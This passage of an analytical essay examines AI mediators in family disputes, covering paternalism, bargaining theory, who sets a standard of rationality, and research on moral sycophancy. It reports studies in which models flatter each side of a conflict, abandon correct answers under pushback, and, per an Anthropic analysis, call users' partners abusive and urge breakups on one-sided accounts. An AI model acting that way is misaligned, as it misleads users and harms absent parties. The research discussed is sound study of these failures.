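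Maya's 90,000 could be that kind of choice, or it could be what Tom told her to accept, and she might give the mediator the same explanation either way. A private conversation with a trained human is the best chance of telling the two apart. *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada*, published in *National Magazine*, proposes structured screening to catch visible danger and a human supervisor to watch for the rest. Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest giving the AI a smaller job, such as showing a human mediator any evidence for or against coercion when she asks for it.

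### The case against protection

The main objection to stepping in is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's choice for her own good. Philosophers call paternalism soft if it only makes sure that a choice is informed and free, and hard if it overrides a choice that already is. Pausing for a day and asking Maya a question in private are soft paternalism. It would be hard paternalism to end the mediation because 90,000 is a terrible price, after she has seen a lawyer and confirmed that nobody is threatening her.

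The distinction is less clear when a model refuses to help. Chang and colleagues count refusing to write the apology as protective, since a good advocate would talk the request through with the woman and let her decide. She can still write her own letter, but a victim whose mediator refuses to record a settlement may have no other quick way to leave.

Mistakes about capacity are especially harmful. If a mediator wrongly concludes that Maya can't make the decision, she may lose a deal she wanted, and Tom could use the finding against her in court. If she objects, people might take her objections as further signs of confusion.

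Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct findings. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 parties lack capacity, and that a model correctly flags 18 of them but also flags 49 (5%) of the other 980. Of the 67 people flagged, 73% would have capacity. Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare enough. A flag is therefore a good reason to offer help or call a human, but not to end the mediation.

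### When it pays to seem irrational

The parties will also adapt to whatever the mediator does. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that seeming irrational can be an advantage in bargaining. If Tom believes that nothing will move Maya, he must meet her price or go without a deal. She has the same advantage whether she is really immovable or only acting.

Suppose both parties care only about money and the mediator proposes the price. A deal is worth 40,000 to them in total, and a price of 200,000 gives each a gain of 20,000. One mediator moves the price by 10,000 in favour of a party who refuses to budge. Another moves it by 10,000 against a party whom the other side calls irrational. The table shows Maya's gain and then Tom's, in thousands.

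| Who uses the tactic | First mediator: refusing to budge | Second mediator: accusing the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Only Maya | 30, 10 | 30, 10 |
| Only Tom | 10, 30 | 10, 30 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 15, 15 |

With the first mediator, Maya gains an extra 10,000 by refusing to budge if Tom is flexible. If both refuse, there is no deal. Let q be the chance that Tom refuses. Maya's expected gain, in thousands, is 20 − 10q if she is flexible and 30 − 30q if she refuses. These are equal when q is one half, and the same is true for Tom. If each refuses half the time, neither can do better by changing, but a quarter of the talks fail and each party gains only 15,000 on average.

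With the second mediator, each party does better by accusing the other, whatever the other does. Maya gets 30 instead of 20 if Tom doesn't accuse her, and 15 instead of 10 if he does. The same is true for Tom, so both make accusations. These cancel out and the price returns to 200,000, but each party spends an assumed 5,000 on legal fees. By trying to allow for irrationality, the mediator has created a prisoner's dilemma.

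A mediator can weaken both incentives by basing its proposals on evidence, such as valuations and the likely result in court, and not letting its protective steps affect the price it proposes. If Tom then claims Maya can't think straight, the most he can get is a pause, an assessment or a suggestion that both see a lawyer. Even a pause could help him if she needs the money soon, so the mediator should keep it short unless it finds evidence of a real problem.

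The mediator's developer has incentives too. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that an agent priced per agreement may favour whoever is best placed to decide quickly. It might also learn to press whichever party gives way more easily, which would reward the other party for refusing to compromise.

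## Who should set the standard of rationality

An AI mediator needs some standard of good reasoning, whether it keeps its judgement of Maya to itself, corrects her or pauses the talks. Suppose she refuses Tom's offer of 210,000 because she would hate to see him keep the house, and would give up 35,000 to prevent it. Refusing loses her 30,000 by a purely financial standard, but it is the right choice by her own, because the offer is worth only 175,000 to her and refusing is worth 180,000. If nobody chooses between these standards, the model will apply whichever one it picked up in training.

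### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Who chose the standard would matter less if all careful thinkers eventually reached the same one. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational, and that fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. If he is right, a capable enough AI mediator could try to work out what a fully rational Maya would want and treat any departure from it as a mistake.

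Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions must hold the same estimate of a probability if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Suppose Maya says she has a 90% chance of getting 230,000 from a judge, Tom says 10%, and neither changes their estimate after hearing the other's. Then either they started from different assumptions or at least one of them isn't an ideal reasoner. The theorem applies only to beliefs about probabilities, so it doesn't cover how much Maya should mind Tom keeping the house.

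In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo and colleagues doubt the assumption that people's values would converge, which they call the "axiom of rational convergence". They treat lasting moral disagreement as normal. On their view, Maya and Tom could disagree forever about what he owes her without either having made an error. They want AI designers to stop looking for a single ethics for every model and to manage such conflicts with standards that vary by context and community.

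Their assumption seems safer for a mediator. Even if Smith is right, nobody knows what ideal reasoners would conclude, and a model's guess would reflect its training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the related point that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but doesn't tell a model how to trade one value against another. But people can also disagree for years because one of them is wrong. If Maya still expects 230,000 after three lawyers have told her 180,000, she has probably made a mistake.

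### Six candidates

| Who sets the standard | How it reaches the model | Why people might accept it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parties | A written agreement that the model reads at the start | They have to live with the result | The stronger party dictates the terms |
| The mediation profession | Codes and examples, in training or in the model's instructions | Mediators have experience of real disputes | Mediators disagree with each other |
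| The law | Rules that developers and mediation companies must follow | It already binds both parties | It leaves most choices open |
| The paying client or host institution | The system prompt, meaning standing instructions that users usually can't see | It runs the service and answers for it | It favours itself |
| The developer | Training | It knows the model best and can test it | One company's values affect millions of disputes |
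| The public | Consultations or votes that feed into training | Everyone affected could have a say | A majority imposes its norms on everyone else |

Professional mediators have the most relevant experience, but they don't share a single standard. As Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out, a facilitative mediator may care more about protecting the parties, and a transformative mediator more about self-determination. An AI agent that follows one approach will give less weight to the main priority of the other.

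The law works well as a minimum standard. It can rule out a deal that Tom got by threats, and some governments have begun to regulate the political neutrality of AI. But it deliberately leaves many choices to individuals. A judge applying the Mental Capacity Act, for example, doesn't have to decide whether Maya's grievance is worth 35,000.

A paying client has the most obvious conflict of interest. Suppose a corporate landlord buys an AI mediator for deposit disputes and writes in the system prompt that tenants who reject a typical settlement are being unreasonable. A tenant would think she was talking to a neutral mediator. In the December 2025 version of its rules for models, OpenAI explained that it gives businesses "broad latitude" because those that restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That argument works for a writing app, whose users can switch to another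 one. It is much weaker here, because the landlord chose the mediator and the tenant can't choose a different one.

Asking the public would avoid leaving the decision to one company, but the public has no single standard either, as Grossmann and colleagues found when they compared Pakistani merchants and bankers. The organizers of a consultation would also have to decide who takes part. *Bargaining Over Bias* observes that designers almost always choose an AI system's fairness settings by themselves, and it simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating those settings in advance. It measures how satisfied the negotiators are, which is separate from how the system then treats the people it affects.

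### The prioritization challenge

Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this problem the "prioritization challenge". An AI agent in a mediation must choose whether to prioritize the values of the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the host institution or the paying client. Whichever it chooses, it will be misaligned with at least one of the others.

Caleb and Jose, the two mediators in the school dispute, both wanted the students to do well, but Caleb put impartiality first and Jose put rapport first. A developer could write both impartiality and rapport into an agent's instructions, but the agent would still have to choose between them whenever they conflicted.

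One of the imaginary agents in the study helps mediators agree before a session on their tone, language and main topics. During the session, it privately alerts anyone who strays from the plan. It would flag Jose's Spanish slang as a breach of neutrality, though Garcia Ayala and colleagues think the slang was necessary to build trust. The agent would follow the rules even though doing so undermined the outcome they were meant to serve.

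Commercial incentives may determine the priorities without anyone discussing them. If a company measures its agent by how satisfied mediators are, the agent may learn to side with mediators. If the company trains later versions on customer feedback, the mediators who use the product most will have the most influence. Maya and Tom have little say in either case.

No choice of who sets the standard will please everyone, but some choices are easier to justify than others. A school or mediation company has an interest in how a dispute ends, but only the parties have to live with the outcome.

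### What developers publish

Developers have already published rankings of their own. OpenAI's is in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says it is organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within whatever the businesses allow.

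In March 2026, OpenAI explained that objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so a model shouldn't drift towards one side because of the tone of a conversation. OpenAI also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but a business that builds a mediator on OpenAI's models hasn't made that promise.

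The October version comes close to addressing Maya's case. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't act as if she has already decided not to send it. By the same reasoning, an AI mediator could ask Maya whether she will still mind about the house in a year, but it shouldn't cut her 35,000 to 10,000 because it expects her to calm down.

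The rules are less helpful when two users want opposite things. In the December 2025 version, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority. This makes sense when one user changes her mind, but in a joint chat Maya and Tom are both users. If Maya asks the model to take her feelings about the house seriously, and Tom then tells it to consider only money, a literal reading favours Tom until Maya gives another instruction. Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in October. A business can fix the problem by giving the model a rule that outranks both parties, but the business then has to choose that rule.

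Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct has a similar gap. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That would count against a mediator that manipulated people into settling. But a mediation involves two humans, and putting humans in control doesn't determine which of them the model should follow.

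Such documents also reflect their writers' values. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The constitution treats the individual who decides for herself as the main object of moral concern, while many traditions put family or community first. Rozenshtein, a law professor whose biography lists Anthropic as his employer, admires the document overall. Anthropic acknowledges that its framework isn't fully neutral.

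Suppose Maya says she can't sell to Tom because her parents are against it. A model that prizes individual choice might treat this as a sign that they are pressuring her. But in some families, it would be strange to ignore her parents' wishes. Following the mediation profession's codes wouldn't remove this bias towards individual choice, because they are also based on self-determination. Under Claude's constitution, the model should show "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, presenting balanced perspectives without arguing for one. This may keep it from telling Maya what to think of her parents' wishes, but it could still ask her more sceptical questions than it asks Tom.

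### The case for letting the parties choose

If Maya and Tom both accept a standard before the mediation begins, neither can impose it on the other. Suppose they agree to these rules before anyone makes an offer:

- The mediator may correct sums, dates and claims about what a court would do, and must show its evidence.
- It accepts each party's goals as that party describes them, though it may ask questions about them.
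- It applies the same rules to both parties, in joint session and in caucus.
- Either party can ask to change the rules, but a change needs both to agree.

The business running the service could put the rules in the system prompt, so that neither party could cancel them alone. Maya then couldn't complain that the mediator was using Tom's standard if it told her that nothing supported an award of 230,000, nor could Tom complain if it declined to call her grievance irrational. Rules also tend to be fairer when people choose them early, because neither side can be sure whom the rules will hurt. Maya and Tom could agree on what this mediator may do without settling what rationality is.

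This argument depends on both of them being free to refuse. Suppose Maya needs money by spring, and Tom's lawyer insists on a clause that requires the mediator to consider only financial loss. She signs because she can't wait. The clause then excludes her only reason for refusing 210,000, and the mediator can cite her signature to justify this. The tenant with the disputed deposit has even less choice, because she will probably click "accept" on terms the landlord's supplier wrote.

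The service could help protect the parties by offering standard rules that a neutral body has drafted, rejecting any clause that rules out one side's reasons in advance, and letting either party leave at any time. But the parties would not have chosen these protections themselves. Someone else, most plausibly the law or the profession, has to limit what one party can get the other to sign.

Maya and Tom may also disagree about the standard itself. If he wants the mediator to consider only money and she wants it to consider everything, they could ask a second mediator to settle the question, but that mediator would need a standard too. So they need a default for when they can't agree. A good default would let the mediator correct claims it can check and leave each party's goals alone.

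Tom could reasonably object that this default isn't neutral, because it is what Maya wanted. But it harms him less than his rule would harm her. He can still decide that her grievance isn't worth paying for and refuse to raise his offer. Under his rule, the mediator would work towards a deal that ignored what she cared about.

Rules can also go out of date. Leo, one of the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, said that parties begin with fixed positions but start to change when a mediation goes well. Maya might begin by wanting to talk only about money, then discover that she mostly wants Tom to admit that he left her with the mortgage. So the parties need to be able to change the rules as they go.

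### Taking preferences as given

Another approach tries to avoid judging anyone's goals. The mediator finds out what each party wants, accepts those goals, and calculates a deal. Mediator.ai does this with a method that the mathematician John Nash published in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950).

Nash's method starts from the disagreement point, which is 180,000 for both Maya and Tom. For every possible deal, it works out how much each party gains over that point. It considers only deals that leave neither party worse off, and picks the one where the two gains, multiplied together, give the largest number. If u is the value of a deal to a party and d is that party's disagreement point, the method maximises

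(u_Maya − d_Maya) × (u_Tom − d_Tom).

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. First, no other deal could make one party better off without hurting the other. Second, parties in identical positions gain equally. Third, removing unchosen options doesn't change the deal. Fourth, the scale on which each party measures value doesn't matter, so Maya can't get a better deal by multiplying her scores by ten. The mediator also doesn't have to decide whether she cares more than Tom does.

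Suppose first that both care only about money, and let p be the price in thousands. Maya gains p − 180. Tom would own a house worth 400 after paying p, so he gains 400 − p − 180, or 220 − p. The product (p − 180)(220 − p) is largest at p = 200, halfway between 180 and 220, so the price is 200,000 and each gains 20,000.

If we include the 35,000 that selling to Tom would cost Maya, her gain falls to p − 35 − 180, or p − 215. The product of their gains, (p − 215)(220 − p), is largest at 217.5, so the price is 217,500 and each gains 2,500. If selling to him cost her 50,000, she would need at least 230,000 and no deal would be possible.

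| | Price | Value to Maya, counting her 35,000 | Compared with a court sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mediator counts the 35,000 | 217,500 | 182,500 | 2,500 better |
| Mediator discards it as irrational | 200,000 | 165,000 | 15,000 worse |

A mediator that discards her 35,000 as irrational will recommend a deal that she ranks below no deal. If she rejects it, both parties may lose the small gain available. If she accepts because she trusts the mediator, she would have done better without one.

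Nash's method can therefore handle a grievance without approving or condemning it, but the size of the grievance is hard to measure. In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the founder of Mediator.ai (username "sanity") explained that even experts struggle to write down a formula for what a party wants from a complicated deal. EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* identifies the founder as Ian Clarke, the creator of Freenet, and dates the launch to April 2026. Clarke's solution relies on language models being better at comparing two drafts than at scoring one. The system interviews each party and uses comparisons to estimate how much each would value a draft. It then searches for good drafts with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and combines the best ones so far.

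A model is therefore predicting Maya's preferences, and its own assumptions can affect the predictions. Suppose she tells the interviewer that she can't bear the thought of Tom in that kitchen. If the model treats this as venting, it may predict that she would prefer 200,000 to a court sale. It has then discarded her 35,000 without calling her irrational, and she may not be able to tell why the proposal is so low.

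The method also requires the mediator to assess Maya's beliefs. If she expects 230,000 from a judge, then by her own estimate even Tom's limit of 220,000 is too low. To find a deal, the mediator has to replace her estimate with 180,000. That may be right, but the mediator is then judging her reasoning and should tell her so.

Parties can exaggerate, too. Each extra 1,000 that Maya claims it would hurt her to sell raises the price by 500, until her claim reaches 40,000 and leaves no room for a deal. If she cared only about money, claiming 35,000 would earn her an extra 17,500. But if Tom also falsely claims that the house is worth only 390,000 to him, he appears unwilling to pay more than 210,000 while she appears to need 215,000, and the system finds no deal although a good one exists.

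Some readers of the launch post objected that the method doesn't account for power. Others replied that it does, because a party with a worse alternative gets less. Suppose a court sale would force Maya to move in a hurry, which would cost her 20,000. Her disagreement point falls to 160,000, and if she otherwise cares only about money, the price falls from 200,000 to 190,000. They may well reach the same deal by themselves. Nash's four conditions don't determine whether Tom should benefit from her having nowhere to go.

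*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a method that needs less information. The mediator knows only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current draft. This could work for a deal with several parts, such as a price, a moving date and the furniture. It helps much less when only the price is in dispute, since Maya will always want it higher and Tom will always want it lower.

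### Letting people judge the drafts

A mediator can also check its predictions with the people concerned. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that looks for common ground on public questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each participant in a group of up to five writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the leading drafts. The participants rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system then writes revised versions, which the participants also rank before choosing between the original winner and the top revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

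In the study by Tessler and colleagues, participants endorsed the AI mediator's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system does not judge whose opinion is rational. Its designers deliberately prioritized combining opinions fairly over assessing their substance, so a participant with a false belief has as much influence as anyone else. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding trustworthy information, for example through an assistant that helps people test their assumptions before the group meets, but warn that such an assistant could also lead people to a conclusion chosen in advance.

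The designers still had to make choices about values. An earlier version of the system could give everyone's preferences equal weight or consider only the most dissatisfied person. Both options require comparing how strongly different people feel, which Tessler and colleagues consider questionable. Both may also reward people who exaggerate. The later system uses rankings instead, but its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct the predictions.

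The system would need changes before it could help Maya and Tom. With two voters who want opposite things, every election over the price is a tie. People also give up very little by agreeing to a statement about the voting age, whereas every extra 1,000 for Maya comes from Tom.

But an AI mediator could borrow the idea of having people rank real drafts. It could privately show Maya several complete deals alongside the court sale and ask her to rank them all. If she ranked the court sale above every deal priced below 215,000, the mediator would learn that her grievance was worth about 35,000 to her, or that she was bluffing. Either way, it would have no reason to propose 200,000 on the theory that she would be happy with it.

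## Whether the judgement follows whoever tells the story

An AI mediator should reach the same view of Maya whoever asks, whatever standard it applies to her. Suppose Tom and Maya separately describe their dispute to the same chatbot. If it tells each of them that the other is being irrational, its judgement depends only on who is describing the dispute.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to when the evidence doesn't warrant it. Moral sycophancy means telling each side of a conflict that it is in the right when that side asks.

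Some difference between Monday and Tuesday would be reasonable. Tom may not mention that he left Maya to pay the mortgage for a year, and Maya may not mention that his offer is 10,000 more than half the value of the house. Anyone who hears only one account will lean towards it. But a careful listener asks what the other person would say before she calls anyone irrational.

### How training can reward agreement

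Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's opinions of its answers. In a common method, people choose the better of two answers to the same message. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices and scores each answer. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

Raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. In the usual formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The training target then multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot originally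 agreed half the time, it would end up agreeing about 88% of the time.

In a personal dispute, only one side rates the AI's answer. If Tom likes hearing that Maya is irrational, he can press the thumbs-up button, but Maya never sees the answer, so she can't press thumbs-down.

The strength of raters' preference for agreement is less clear. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice and found that the preferred answers validated the user's feelings 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the rejected ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreement, often strongest where the user was right.

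The results for moral and interpersonal claims are more worrying. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, people preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, even when such a claim was invalid. In Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries, raters preferred the less agreeable answer 2 points more often. So a developer may be able to avoid much of the problem by choosing the raters and their instructions carefully.

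Developers also use models as raters, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this can go wrong. They had Claude write marking criteria for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on each set of criteria, and another on criteria for the opposite value. The models trained on the appealing values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, and those trained on the opposite values did so in 36.9%.

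The difference is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random had no consistent effect. But a developer would want to reward empathy and social harmony in a mediator.

### The same conflict from both sides

Cheng and colleagues tested directly for moral sycophancy using posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the voters had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. They then gave a model the two versions separately and asked only whether the narrator was at fault. A model that agreed with the voters would clear the original writer and blame the other person.

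The 11 models tested cleared both people in 48% of the pairs on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and GPT-4o in 40%. The highest rate was 68%, for a small Llama model. In one pair, a mother told her daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid," and the daughter then refused to help her. GPT-4o cleared them both, while Gemini cleared only the daughter.

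Testing in pairs has an advantage over checking whether a model agrees with Reddit voters. A model that disagrees with them may just have different moral views, but that wouldn't explain why it sides with the mother when she asks and with the daughter when the daughter asks.

The score still can't fully separate leniency from siding with whoever asks, because the researchers asked only about the narrator and allowed only two answers. A model that never blamed anyone would clear both people in every pair, yet it might treat Maya and Tom equally well in a joint session.

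*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project by Wang, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. A model that clears the mother may therefore be judging a milder quarrel than the one the daughter described. This is only partly reassuring for a mediator, because real parties leave out details too. If Tom never mentions the mortgage, a model that treats his account as complete will misjudge Maya even if it is not sycophantic.

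Cheng and colleagues also let the models answer freely. The models validated both narrators' feelings in 60% of pairs. This may not be a fault, since a good mediator would acknowledge both parties' feelings. *FIGS* (2026) criticises this part of the benchmark for counting warmth as sycophancy, and shows that deliberately cold replies pass. The models also accepted both narrators' framing of the conflict in 76% of pairs, which is more serious. If a model agrees with Tom that the dispute is about a generous offer, and with Maya that it is about a year of unpaid mortgage, it has missed what they disagree about.

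### Instructions and access

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the test on the same 1,591 pairs with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They ran the test with no special instructions and with three sets of instructions. They also asked the model factual questions and then repeatedly challenged its answers.

| Instructions to the model | Cleared both sides | Correct on factual questions after repeated challenges |
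| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge claims on their merits, and change position only for new evidence or a good reason | 19% | 82% |
| None | 25% | 60% |
| Be supportive, and criticise only gently | 41% | 45% |
| Put agreement first, even over accuracy | 63% | 9% |

When nobody challenged it, the model did about equally well on a general knowledge test under all four conditions, so the instructions seem to have changed how readily it gave way rather than its knowledge. The instruction "Be supportive, and criticise only gently" raised the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both sides from 25% to 41%, though it sounds sensible for a mediator. Under the strictest instructions, the share was still almost one in five.

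Customers may not like the strict version. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale for respect, the strict version averaged 3.66 and the most agreeable one 4.47. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have minded the way it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. A mediator that was both warm and firm might do better.

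The results also depend on how people reach the model. Most researchers test models through an interface for programmers, while the public uses a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions and other features. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four models both ways on 1,000 of the pairs. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often in the public version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides less often there, in 43% of pairs compared with 82% through the programmers' interface.

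Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps. When Klem and Peters gave a public version the same pair three times, the result was the same each time in 91% of cases. They couldn't tell which features of the public versions caused the gaps. A company that builds a mediator on one of these models adds its own instructions, so it needs to test the finished product rather than rely on a published score for the model.

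### What Anthropic found in real conversations

In its April 2026 study, Anthropic looked for sycophancy in roughly 38,000 real conversations where people wanted personal guidance, the kind of requests that Reddit posts stand in for. It used a Claude model as an automatic grader to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of all the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%.

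In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. In another, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of the relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Across guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Part of this gap may come from how Anthropic measured sycophancy. The grader looked for Claude abandoning its position when challenged, which can only happen in conversations with pushback.

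Anthropic then used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. In some, the user criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied "a flood of one-sided detail". Claude wrote two replies to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution.

To test the result, Anthropic used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared as feedback. It had the new models continue each conversation as though they had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has already said. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected.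 Opus 4.7 said that the texts themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The halved rate comes from these deliberately difficult cases, so it doesn't show that the 25% in ordinary use has fallen to about 12%. Anthropic had no version of the new model without the extra training to compare it with. It warns that its grader may misclassify conversations, that Claude's users don't represent the public, and that transcripts don't show what people did afterwards. Claude models graded the training and the results. If they all miss the same fault, such as a reply that ignores the absent person, the test wouldn't show that the training had failed to correct it.

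*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions, and found more extreme cases. In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users to leave or block them. The users had asked questions such as "am I wrong" and mostly accepted the verdict.

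Severe cases of this kind of moral judgement, including those not about partners, made up about 1 in 2,100 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Some of the partners may have been abusive. The researchers worked from machine-written summaries, so they can't say how many of the labels were wrong. But Claude had heard from only one person in each couple, and an abuser can use the same words, as one does in Garcia Ayala and colleagues' illustration.

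Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion more thumbs-up ratings than average, but their ratings were below average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgements. A developer who trains on immediate reactions will mostly miss the regret that comes later. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably give lower scores to replies that risked distortion.

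### What agreement does to the quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agreeable model makes people less willing to repair a relationship. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit voters had blamed the narrator. Each read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the voters. Compared with those whose reply agreed with the voters, people who read the supportive reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right.

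In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. Those with the agreeable model felt about 1 point more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its replies 9% higher. The agreeable model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the result.

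Everyone in these experiments dealt with a model, so part of the gap may exist because the less agreeable model made people more willing to apologise. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic model didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both findings can be right, because blame and willingness to apologise are different things. Still, the harm from an agreeable model may be smaller when measured against a neutral model than against one that tells people they are wrong.

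Repeated use of a sycophantic model may also make real-life social interactions slightly less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a model every other day. Those with the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with these interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral model, though they didn't spend less time with other people. If Maya has confided in an agreeable chatbot for three weeks, she may find Tom a little harder to talk to and an even-handed mediator cold.

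### What carries over when both parties are present

These studies all gave the model one person to please. In a joint chat, telling Maya that Tom is being irrational would please her and annoy him, so the model should be less inclined to flatter one person by simply agreeing with them. It might instead flatter them both, or avoid saying anything that either could dislike.

In caucus, the model again talks with one party at a time. Adri does this from the start, because it interviews the parties privately. Suppose Maya and Tom care only about money, so that both would gain from any price between 180,000 and 220,000. If the model is too encouraging and each comes to expect 25,000 too much from the court, Maya will refuse anything below 205,000 and Tom will refuse to pay more than 195,000. No price is then acceptable to both, even though the model encouraged them equally.

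In the ELEPHANT tests, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the person it was talking to. GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and one of the Llama models went from 67% to 68%. This suggests that models side with the narrator in large part because they get a one-sided account, and not only because they tend to please the user. If so, hearing from both parties should help a good deal, provided both give a full account.

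But a model could still favour one party in a joint session. Hale and Gratch warn that the biases models learn from human writing could stop them from being neutral mediators. A model could also come to favour one party in at least five other, more mundane ways, some of which researchers have tested only in other settings.

There is direct evidence from debates that judges favour whoever speaks first. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Half the debates put the correct side first, so the judges must have chosen the first speaker about 61% of the time. A mediator doesn't pick a winner, so the effect on its questions and summaries could be smaller. But if Tom opens by calling Maya's refusal irrational, the model may treat her reply as a defence against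 that charge. A developer can check for this by running the same dispute in both orders, a form of party-swap test.

**Who writes more.** A party who writes 2,000 words may gain an advantage over one who writes 100, but this is an inference from little evidence. Anthropic listed large amounts of one-sided detail among the ways users draw out sycophantic replies, but didn't report how much the detail mattered by itself. Some advantage would be fair, since a longer account may contain more evidence. But the model may wrongly treat every claim Maya hasn't answered as one she accepts. To avoid this, it could list Tom's main claims and ask Maya about each, which would also help if Tom had used another chatbot to write them.

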